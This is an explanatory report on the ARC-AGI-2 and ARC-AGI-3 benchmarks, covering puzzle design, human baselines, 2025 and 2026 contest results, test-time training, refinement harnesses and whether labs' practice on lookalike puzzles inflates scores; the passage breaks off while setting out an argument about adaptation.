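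One rule, such as "objects fall down", was usually enough to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, but most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require the solver to combine rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed rectangle, rescale the coloured objects and fit each object into the hole that matches its shape. In another, the solver has to place objects in sequence, with the position and orientation of each depending on the one before. Elsewhere, something in the grid determines how the rule applies, or the solver has to infer a symbol's meaning from the examples.

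The new puzzles also have larger grids with more objects, which lowers the accuracy of any solver that predicts grids directly. At 99% accuracy per cell, the chance of getting a whole grid right falls from 37% for 100 cells to 2% for 400.

To keep out near-duplicates, reviewers compared the candidate puzzles and flagged any two that a single program could probably solve. The organisers then divided the evaluation puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets whose average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. Scores on different sets should therefore be easier to compare than they were for ARC-AGI-1, although developers can still tune their systems to the public puzzles.

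ARC-AGI-2's defence against brute-force search mostly worked. Icecuber, the program that won the 2020 contest, fell from 17.0% on the old semi-private set to 1.6% on the new one. More selective search can still solve some of the puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses the grids, using hand-written pattern detectors to choose where to look first. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each.

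### How well people do

ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025. They worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes. Each received $115 to $150, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. The organisers kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved at least one of its test inputs within two attempts. Participants' occupations, mathematical training and experience with puzzles were not clearly related to how well they did.

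Several human scores are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | The share of puzzles that at least two people solved, wholly or in part |
| 75% | The success rate on each puzzle, averaged over the final collection |
| 66% | The share of successful attempts, apparently on the same final collection |
| 62% | The share of successful attempts on everything tested, including puzzles that the organisers later dropped |
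| 60% | The average human score that ARC Prize publishes |
| 53% or less | An outside estimate for the semi-private evaluation set |

The 75% and 66% differ because the first counts every puzzle equally, while the second gives more weight to puzzles that more people tried. Suppose two people try one puzzle and both solve it, while ten try another and four solve it. The average across puzzles is 70%, but only 50% of attempts succeeded. Both figures also seem to include the public training puzzles, which the organisers put there because most people solved them easily. That makes the figures too high to use as baselines for the evaluation sets.

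The lowest estimate of the human success rate comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. A chart by Chollet and colleagues shows that about 4.8 people on average solved each semi-private puzzle, and ARC Prize says nine or ten people tried each one, which implies a rate of 48 to 53%. But there may have been fewer attempts. Chollet and colleagues recorded 13,405 attempts on 1,848 test inputs, or about 7.3 each, and 4.8 out of 7.3 is 66%. The published average of 60%, which Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* also gives, lies between these estimates and is the most reasonable baseline for contest scores.

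The testing conditions probably lowered the average. Looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, and people paid per solution had an incentive to skip hard puzzles. The way puzzles were selected raised the average. If only one person in nine could solve a puzzle and nine people tried it, there would be a 26% chance that two or more succeeded and the puzzle qualified as solvable by ordinary people.

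On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, crowd workers averaged 60.2% with two attempts. The average person therefore seems to do about as well on ARC-AGI-2, though the two groups worked under different conditions and the newer group had a stronger incentive to succeed. The ARChitects' system scored more than 50 points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. By this measure, AI ability was more uneven in spring 2025 than it had appeared at the end of 2024.

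*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, reports that people took about five minutes on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Chollet and colleagues had earlier reported a median of 2.3 minutes and an average of 2.7 minutes per attempt on ARC-AGI-2. Their figures may be lower because they include easy puzzles and count each test input separately. *Think Fast* (2026), which rates AI models by how long their tasks take people, uses the same human data but only for the public evaluation puzzles. Solving times for those puzzles ranged from 1.45 minutes at the 10th percentile to 19.93 minutes at the 90th, which is consistent with the five-minute average.

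### The 2025 contest

The first contest on ARC-AGI-2 ran from 26 March to 3 November 2025. The prize for reaching 85% on the private set went unclaimed, as it had in 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* lists the five best teams:

| Team | ARC-AGI-2 private set, 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 private set, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24.03% | – |
| The ARChitects | 16.53% | 53.5% |
| MindsAI | 12.64% | 55.5% |
| Lonnie | 6.67% | – |
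| Guillermo Barbadillo | 6.53% | 40% |

NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, started from the ARChitects' 2024 system, including its test-time training, and added a large amount of synthetic training data. It also used components based on the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Its entry cost about $0.20 per puzzle to run. NVIDIA attributes the win to synthetic data, test-time training and careful engineering rather than giant models or brute-force search.

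The ARChitects replaced their 2024 model, which wrote each grid in a fixed order from the top left, with a masked-diffusion model. The new model started with the cells hidden and filled them in over several passes, in whatever order suited the grid. It could also revise its own draft. As before, the system scored candidate answers using several perspectives on the puzzle.

MindsAI still fine-tuned on each puzzle and voted over transformed copies, but it changed how it trained the model beforehand. One addition was tokenizer dropout, which randomly varies how the program splits a grid into tokens so that the model does not depend on one way of splitting it.

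Barbadillo tried to combine the two approaches that had done best in 2024, test-time training and program writing. Barbadillo's *Solution Summary* describes the aim as a cycle in which a solver searches for an answer, learns from its failed attempts and searches again. Combining the two had helped most teams in 2024, but Barbadillo placed only fifth with it on the harder puzzles.

*ARC Prize 2025* credits test-time training with the top scores of both 2024 and 2025, but gives no ablation to support this for 2025. The scores set only loose limits on its contribution. NVARC scored 24 points, so test-time training can't have contributed more than that. Its use alone also can't explain why NVARC scored about 21 points more than the system it grew out of, because both used it. Most of that difference must come from the synthetic data, the TRM components and the engineering, or from test-time training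 working better on a better-prepared model.

In Cole and Osman's 2024 experiments, fine-tuning helped the model with full preparatory training far more than it helped the others. If the same holds for ARC-AGI-2, no fixed share of a score can be credited to the weight updates, because their effect depends on the earlier training. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), an independent paper despite its title, describes a similar dependence. Its solver combines LoRA updates on each puzzle with altered copies of the puzzle and a score pooled across those copies. According to the paper, the altered copies widen the range of rules the solver considers, and the updates improve its reasoning about the particular puzzle.

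CompressARC, which starts each puzzle from random weights and trains only on that puzzle, solved 4% of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

### Why the scores stopped at 24%

The contest's limits on computing power probably explain only part of why the gains stopped in 2025. Entries could spend about 20 cents per puzzle, while ARC Prize put the best verified commercial model of late 2025 at 37.6% for $2.20. That is about 1.6 times NVARC's score for 11 times the money, and the commercial model was also much larger, so even that gain isn't due to spending alone. Time limits did hurt some entries. McGovern could fit only a small fraction of TRM's usual training into the contest. But on ARC-AGI-1, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck found that about 20 times more test-time training typically added five or six points, and gains of that size would not have taken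 NVARC from 24% to 85%.

More recent small models show a similar pattern. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights that the IT company's researchers trained from scratch on ARC data. One copy solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, and an ensemble of eight solved about 22%, a gain of about five points for roughly eight times the computing.

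Model size explains little at this level of performance. The table sets out what small systems achieved on the two tests.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber (brute-force search, 2020) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| The ARChitects, 2024 | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| CompressARC, 76,000 weights | 20% | 4% |
| The 67-cent transformer | 44% | 7% |
| TRM, 7 million weights plus embeddings | 45% | 8% |
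| Cognizant's transformer, 75 million weights | About 76% | About 17% |

The first two rows give semi-private scores and the others come mainly from public puzzles, so small differences mean nothing. Still, the ARChitects' 2024 model, with 8 billion weights, was far larger than any other network in the table and scored lowest on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026 another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, well above NVARC's winning score in 2025. A small network can evidently solve about a third of these puzzles, but none of these results comes near 85%, so size may matter more at higher scores.

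A third explanation is that the systems lacked the concepts the new puzzles require. mvakde argues that every concept in the ARC evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. That may be true of the basic ideas, since Chollet and colleagues restricted ARC-AGI-2 to the same core knowledge as before, but a network trained on the old puzzles may not have learned those ideas in a form it can use elsewhere. Chollet and colleagues say that, as far as they know, every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is entirely new, whereas some ARC-AGI-1 puzzles used simple patterns that also occur elsewhere. NVARC's success with synthetic data fits the view that the earlier systems lacked wider practice.

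*ARC Prize 2025* claims more broadly that the reasoning of current AI systems depends on how much knowledge of a field they absorbed in training. The organisers noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although their prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training. They also suggested that a system can now overfit to ARC without seeing any hidden puzzles, because the public and hidden puzzles are so similar. They couldn't say how much this had raised scores.

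Chollet and colleagues put most weight on composition, the need to combine several steps. If a solver applied each rule correctly 56% of the time and a puzzle needed three independent rules, it would solve about 18% of such puzzles. At that rate, a score of 2.5% would require more than six rules per puzzle. Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as usually combining two or more rules, so composition is unlikely to account for the entire drop unless the individual rules are also harder.

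Removing the easy puzzles probably accounts for another part of the drop. The ARChitects solved 53.5 of the 100 private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, and the pooled 2020 entries had already solved 49 by brute force. If the ARChitects solved all 49 of those, they solved only 4.5 of the other 51, or 9%. If their successes were spread evenly, they solved about 53% of the other 51. Their 2024 score on puzzles that resist brute force must lie between 9% and 53%, and the lower it was, the less of the drop is left to attribute to composition.

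Test-time training in particular may struggle with long chains of steps because a network that writes a grid directly does a fixed amount of computation for each cell, even after its weights are updated. It cannot place four objects and then use the result to place the fifth unless its design lets it revise a draft. The ARChitects' 2025 system and TRM can both revise drafts. The ARChitects' score rose from 2.5% to 16.53% after they adopted this approach, but they also changed much else, and the two scores come from different hidden sets. NVARC scored higher with an improved version of the older design, so revising drafts was not the only way to improve.

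Missing concepts and missing combinations are hard to tell apart, because an unfamiliar combination of familiar rules is also new to the network. In the experiments of Deliège and colleagues, a full update taught a network simple unfamiliar moves, but it used ten examples per puzzle, while ARC-AGI-2 usually provides two to four. Synthetic data could have helped NVARC by supplying new rules or more combinations of old ones, and we can't tell which from the contest score.

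Combining different kinds of solver also raised scores somewhat. Case and Danger ran AlexNot together with NVARC's 2025 system and reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, 7.5 points above NVARC's private score, although the leaderboard uses a different set of puzzles. If the two sets are as comparable as the organisers intended, NVARC misses a little over half of the puzzles that AlexNot solves. This agrees with the 2024 evidence that program search and direct prediction succeed on different puzzles.

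In January 2026, the organisers thought that engineering was now the main obstacle to 85% accuracy, but that reaching it cheaply still required new scientific ideas. The next contest tested that view within the year.

### The 2026 contest

The 2026 contest opened on 25 March, with entries due by 2 November. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* kept the target of 85% on the private set, barred internet access during evaluation and required prizewinners to release their code. The results came out on 4 December. According to the news report *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. Tufa Labs came second, and four teams passed 85%.

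The winning score was almost four times that of 2025 and about 30 points above the average human score. Chen's system ran offline on open-source AI. The organisers were right that engineering could reach 85%, but too pessimistic about doing it at low cost, at least if the computing allowance stayed roughly the same. If they raised it between the two contests, some of the improvement came from better hardware.

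The result also weakens a doubt raised in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, that people may have scored so low because many puzzles have several valid answers, only one of which counts. Such puzzles can't be common if an offline program finds the intended answer to nine puzzles out of ten. More likely, the human average is low because many of the puzzles are hard for most people in the time they were willing to spend.

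The four systems' methods are less clear than their scores. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, mainly in connection with the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. This does not settle whether the winners updated their models' weights, because Chollet and colleagues use "test-time adaptation" both for fine-tuning on a puzzle and for search with fixed weights, including the written reasoning of commercial models. Faisal does not specify in the report which method Chen or Tufa Labs used for ARC-AGI-2, but anyone can check the winning entries' public code.

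| System | Score | Set | Updates the weights for each puzzle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects, 2024 system | 2.5% | Semi-private | Yes |
| NVARC, 2025 | 24.03% | Private | Yes |
| NVARC with AlexNot, 2026 | 31.53% | Kaggle leaderboard | Yes, in the NVARC part |
| Network with 76 million weights, 2026 | 35.69% | Kaggle leaderboard | Unclear |
| Fields Model, 2026 | 91.25% | Private | Unclear |

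NVARC was already updating its weights for each puzzle in 2025, so the increase from 24.03% to 91.25% in 2026 does not measure what such updates add. If Chen's system also updates its weights for each puzzle, the 67-point gain comes from everything else that changed, including any improvement in the updates themselves. If it keeps its weights fixed, a solver can reach 91% without such updates.

Results from commercial models suggest that a strong general model with fixed weights can nearly match the contest winner. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, more than three months before the contest closed. However, the model ran on a company's servers, without the contest's limit on computing.

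Stronger open models are the most likely source of most of the gain, though the evidence is indirect. No 2025 entry passed 25%, but a year later four teams passed 85%. Something available to every team explains this better than one team's discovery would, and every team had access to better open models. But the contest also required earlier winners to publish their code, so one good technique could have spread quickly among the leading teams.

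The gains measured on ARC-AGI-1 support the same conclusion. In the 2024 experiments, test-time training added between 7 and 30 points. If Chen's system used it and gained 30 points, the system would still have scored about 61% without it, more than twice NVARC's result. This assumes that the gains are similar on ARC-AGI-2. They could be larger, because a stronger model may make better use of the updates, or smaller, because a model that already solves most puzzles has less left to gain.

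Separating the effect of adaptation from that of the newer model would take an experiment like the one Li and colleagues ran in 2024. Someone would run the winning pipeline on the same hidden puzzles with adaptation on and off, first with the open model the team used in 2026 and then with one from 2025. The organisers' concern about overfitting would remain even after this experiment. An open model released in 2026 may have been trained on a great many ARC-like puzzles, and a high score without adaptation would not show how much of the skill came from that practice.

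## Solving the puzzles without changing the model's weights

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, six weeks after the first ARC Prize contest closed. o3 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. ARC Prize tested a preview version, which scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The ARChitects' system, which fine-tunes its model on each puzzle, had scored 56% on the same set. OpenAI has not described updating o3's weights during the test, and ARC Prize's explanation of the score does not depend on such updates.

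### What o3 did and what it cost

ARC Prize ran o3 at two settings that OpenAI chose. They differed in how many samples, or separate attempts, the model produced for each puzzle.

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Semi-private score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation score | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per semi-private puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

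The costs are estimated from the price of a related model, o3-pro, at $80 per million tokens. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

o3's lower setting used 33.5 million tokens on the semi-private set, and the higher one used 5.7 billion. Both used about 56,000 tokens per sample, but the higher setting took about 170 times as many samples and scored 12 points higher. ARC Prize did not explain how o3 turned its samples into the answers it submitted.

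Chollet had thought of earlier language models as stores of small programs that a prompt can retrieve but not recombine. He thought o3 could recombine them. He viewed a chain of thought as a program written in ordinary language, and he guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains for one that solves the puzzle, with some kind of evaluator model guiding the search. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which uses a neural network to guide its search through sequences of moves.

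Chollet also saw two weaknesses in such a system. A computer can run a Python program and check its output against the demonstration pairs, but another model has to judge a program written in ordinary language, and its judgement may fail on unfamiliar material. And o3 depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned from its own games.

We can't tell from the token counts whether he was right. A 56,000-token sample has room for trying ideas and backtracking, but a model could also produce one by reasoning at length without an evaluator, then take a vote across samples. In both cases, o3 adapts to the puzzle through the text it generates.

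The evidence gives less support to his stronger conclusion that o3 proved "architecture is everything". OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The 23-point drop on ARC-AGI-1 could come from less practice on ARC puzzles, less computation per puzzle or other changes to the model.

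The released models were also hard to test at their highest settings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that o4-mini, a smaller model related to o3, returned answers to only 29 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at its highest setting. The testers asked people not to cite its accuracy on those 29, because the puzzles a model finishes are likely to be the easier ones.

The small contest solvers were closer to o3 than their individual scores suggest. Chollet noted that a large ensemble of them could score 81% on the private set, between o3's two scores on the semi-private set.

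### Proposing, checking and revising

Many later systems run a model in a loop. The organisers' report *ARC Prize 2025* defines a refinement loop as any process that repeatedly turns a program into a slightly better one using a feedback signal. This includes test-time training, where the weights are the program and the loss is the feedback, but the loops described here revise text or code rather than weights.

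In a puzzle about falling blocks, such a loop might run like this:

1. The model proposes a rule as a short Python function: every coloured cell drops to the bottom of its column.
2. The harness, the software around the model, runs the function on each demonstration input and compares the result with the known output. The grids for pairs A and B match, but pair C has six wrong cells.
3. The harness sends the mismatch back to the model, which notices that the grey cells in pair C never moved.
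4. The model revises the function so that grey cells stay put and block whatever falls on them. All three pairs now match, and the harness applies the function to the test input.

Poetiq, a startup, published this kind of harness for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize verified that it raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported comparable gains with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq reached 75% on the public evaluation set in December 2025, for under $8 per puzzle, by switching to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and adjusting its prompt and code. The organisers stress that a loop only helps if the underlying model already knows enough about the kind of task.

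Something similar may happen inside a reasoning model with no external harness. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower version, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. The organisers interpret the longer chain as more rounds of exploring and checking. They also found passages in several models' reasoning where the model rejected its own draft.

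Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a stronger solver, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. It generates up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle by reasoning in text, using images of the grids or writing code, and produces each candidate without access to the others. A judge model then runs three times, each time reading the reasoning behind all the candidates together and giving two points to its first choice and one to its second. The two grids with the most points become the solver's two attempts. The solver scored 72.9% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 at $38.99 per puzzle, while the best single model at the time scored 54.2%.

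Land also tried iterative refinement, but it lowered his score because successive drafts tend to stay close to the first idea. He argues that on puzzles single models fail, the right answer is usually one that only a few candidates propose. His judge solved seven more test inputs than a majority vote would have.

This result may not contradict Poetiq's, because the two methods used different models and prompts, and nobody has compared them on equal terms. They also fail in different ways. A loop can stop at the first rule that fits the demonstration pairs, even if that rule is wrong. About 9% of Li and colleagues' fitting programs gave the wrong answer on the test input. Land's method can choose among several rules that all fit, but it can't find the right idea if none of the candidates contains it. One public puzzle shows shapes that a person might see as spaceships, with coloured particles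 inside them at the exhaust end. The solver has to move the particles to the nose, and all 29 candidates got it wrong.

### Scores and costs by late 2026

Since then, models on their own have scored higher than these systems. The highest scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, are 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the second from OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, a model taking these two tests receives the puzzle and returns a grid, without a harness and, by default, without the ability to run code.

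Ten entries in the list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and none scores higher. They are models from three companies, so the most likely cause of the shared limit is one or two puzzles with a faulty or ambiguous answer, though the models could also share a weakness.

Smaller and open models have also improved. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, whose name indicates 27 billion weights, scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in August 2026. NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24% by fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model on each puzzle. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, whose weights are public, reached 78.1% in October, two weeks before the 2026 contest closed. This supports the view that better open models produced much of the 2026 jump in contest scores, although a model that runs well on DeepSeek's servers may not fit on the contest's hardware.

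Costs are harder to compare than scores. The table gives the figures that exist.

| System | Test set | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | 56.0% | About $0.02 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Land's solver, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | 94.5% | $11.40 |
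| NVARC, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| Land's solver, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Only the ARChitects and NVARC updated their models' weights for each puzzle, and their entries are by far the cheapest. The o3 preview scored about 20 points more than the ARChitects at roughly 1,300 times the cost. That ratio overstates the difference, because the contest figures estimate computing costs while the others are retail prices that include a company's margin.

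Prices also fell quickly. About 14 months after o3's expensive run, Land's solver beat it at one four-hundredth of the price. *Results* gives no costs for the models that now score above 90%, and Faisal's news report gives none for the 2026 contest winners, so it is unclear which approach is cheaper for scores at that level.

### Had the laboratories practised on ARC-like puzzles?

A high score with fixed weights could mean that the model works out each new rule while it reasons, or that it practised so many similar puzzles in training that little is left to work out. The organisers believe such practice has inflated scores on both static versions of ARC-AGI. This kind of overfitting is newer than memorising test answers, and it depends on how much knowledge of the field a model has absorbed.

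The paper *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a model could learn to solve the hidden puzzles without anyone seeing them. A laboratory asks the model to invent new ARC-style puzzles and solve them. Because ARC answers are easy to check, the laboratory can keep the reasoning that led to correct ones, train the model on it and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, the practice set covers so many of the possible rules that most hidden puzzles closely resemble one in it. In terms of Chollet's formula, the skill would come from vast experience.

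The organisers have little direct evidence. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colours without being prompted, which is a good sign that its training included ARC material. But the colour scheme is public, and knowing that 3 means green does not help anyone find the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle. The organisers also don't know whether any training on ARC material was deliberate.

There is also evidence that practice doesn't explain everything. According to the same paper, language models that answer without a chain of thought still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 as of March 2026. They learn from much the same text as reasoning models, so reading about ARC is clearly not enough to solve its puzzles. This doesn't rule out that reasoning models practiced, because the suspected practice would happen in the later stage of training that teaches a model to reason.

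The organisers also point to 2025's results in other fields, including gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as a sign that AI reasoning works wherever the model has enough knowledge and the answers can be checked. The results fit equally well with a general improvement in the models' reasoning that raised ARC scores along with everything else.

ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing public and semi-private scores, which it expects to agree within three points for ARC-AGI-2. This comparison can't show whether a system has practised on lookalike puzzles, because such practice would raise both scores together. A better test would use hidden puzzles that are easy for people but differ in style from anything public, as the organisers now recommend to test designers.

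The answer may not favour one kind of solver much, since contest teams such as NVARC practised on synthetic puzzles too.

### ARC-AGI-3, where the number of moves is the score

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and each turn either presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls or the goal and has to discover both by experiment. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the ideas of earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones.

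Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level the first time they played. People "solve 100%" of ARC-AGI-3 in the sense that every game met this standard. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes.

The score rewards finishing with few actions. For each level, the designers ranked the people who completed it by how many actions they took and chose the upper median, for example the third-best of five, as the human baseline h. If the system takes a actions, its score for the level is

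S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 would score 1%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a run after five times that baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so a system that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A system that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many moves as the baseline on each scores 25%. The total score is the average over all games.

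A percentage on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore not the share of games solved, and an average person does not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next generation, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

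### Hand-made harnesses

ARC Prize ran these tests with a bare harness because it wanted the score to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the human ingenuity in the software around it. In a short prompt, ARC Prize told the model that it was playing a game, that it should win, and that its reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize saw further support for this choice of harness in an experiment with richer harnesses that it had commissioned from outside researchers.

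A team at Duke University built a harness that lets the model write and run Python code to search the record of its own moves. The team developed it on three public games, and the model solved all three with it in about as many moves as people take. ARC Prize then tried the harness on the other public games with Opus 4.6. On a variant of one game, TR87, the model scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On another, BP35, it scored 0% with or without it.

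The harness carried over almost perfectly to one new game, TR87, and not at all to another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described this as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one, but neither was among the three games the Duke team had worked with. ARC Prize concluded that gains from engineered harnesses do not transfer to unseen games, but the experiment better supports the claim that transfer was erratic. It also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send valid moves, so its score of zero on TR87 without the harness had some other cause.

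### What the model can remember between moves

Memory was a large part of that cause, at least for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 but only 7.8% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's researchers examined its play and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still read its past moves and the brief notes attached to them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

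The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 42 frames, fewer than some games need.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from move to move and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. On the public games, Sol's score roughly tripled, from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many tokens. The gain is often quoted as 7.8% to 38.3%, or about fivefold, but the 7.8% comes from the semi-private games.

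The same mismatch affects the claim that Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5, which had set the record a few days earlier. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model's 30.2% is also a semi-private score. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones in its launch paper, but as harder in its testing policy. Sol's higher public score under the official harness fits the launch paper's description.

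Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can switch on. He admitted that companies would then be tested under different conditions, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were published.

ARC Prize now reports results separately for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own tools for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares them on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort.

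| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning per move raises the score by 24 points. With the adapter, it makes almost no difference because medium effort already scores close to the ceiling. A plausible explanation is that Astra uses much of the extra reasoning under the Standard harness to reconstruct what it had already worked out. More effort also costs less in total because Astra finishes in fewer moves.

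Astra's play looks like real adaptation to each game. ARC Prize observed it writing down the mechanics as logical rules and inventing shorthand to track the game's state. It used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, with an average saving of 51.7%, according to R&D World. It did this within a single conversation, with no reported change to its weights. The high-effort adapter run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $20 for a human tester.

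Astra's success also changes how to interpret the low scores from the summer. The harness caused some of the gap between one model's 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and its 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a gap that suggests the model had merely practised static puzzles. The harness did not cause all of it, because Sol remained far below 100% even with its memory intact. The near-perfect scores that followed within months leave the question of practice open again, since laboratories can also generate lookalike games. ARC Prize noted that saturating the test does not prove general intelligence, because its games are bounded and deterministic.

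By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and Faisal reports that it used a provider adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 97.72%. *Results* does not list the harness beside each score, so these figures may not be comparable. Other models score far lower on ARC-AGI-3's games despite doing well on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a similar 83.9% on the puzzles and 72.44% on the games.

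### The 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3

The contest entries had to run offline. Tufa Labs, an AI research group, won a preview contest in August 2025 with a score of 12.58%, using a small image network that learned which actions would change the screen. In June 2026 the group won the first interim prize with a small open language model that treats each game as a coding problem. ARC Prize says the model writes and runs Python while it plays, much as the Duke harness does.

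Tufa Labs also won the final contest, with 72.56% according to Faisal. That was well short of the 100% needed for the $700,000 grand prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* had reserved for the first eligible agent to reach that score. The winning entry scored about ten points above GPT-6 Astra's best result with the Standard harness. But the two systems played different hidden games, and contest teams could tailor their software to ARC-AGI-3, whereas the official leaderboard tries to exclude software tailored in this way.

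## Whether the ARC results show that adaptation evens out AI ability

Test-time training raised scores on puzzles that had defeated much larger models, which makes a broad conclusion tempting. Perhaps AI ability is uneven because models don't adapt, and models that did would lose most of their odd weaknesses. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Models with fixed weights failed easy puzzles because they could not learn a new rule from a few examples.
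2. Training on those examples raised scores sharply.
3. Adaptation was therefore the missing ingredient.
4. Models fail other tasks that people find easy for the same reason.
5. Adaptation would therefore even out AI ability.

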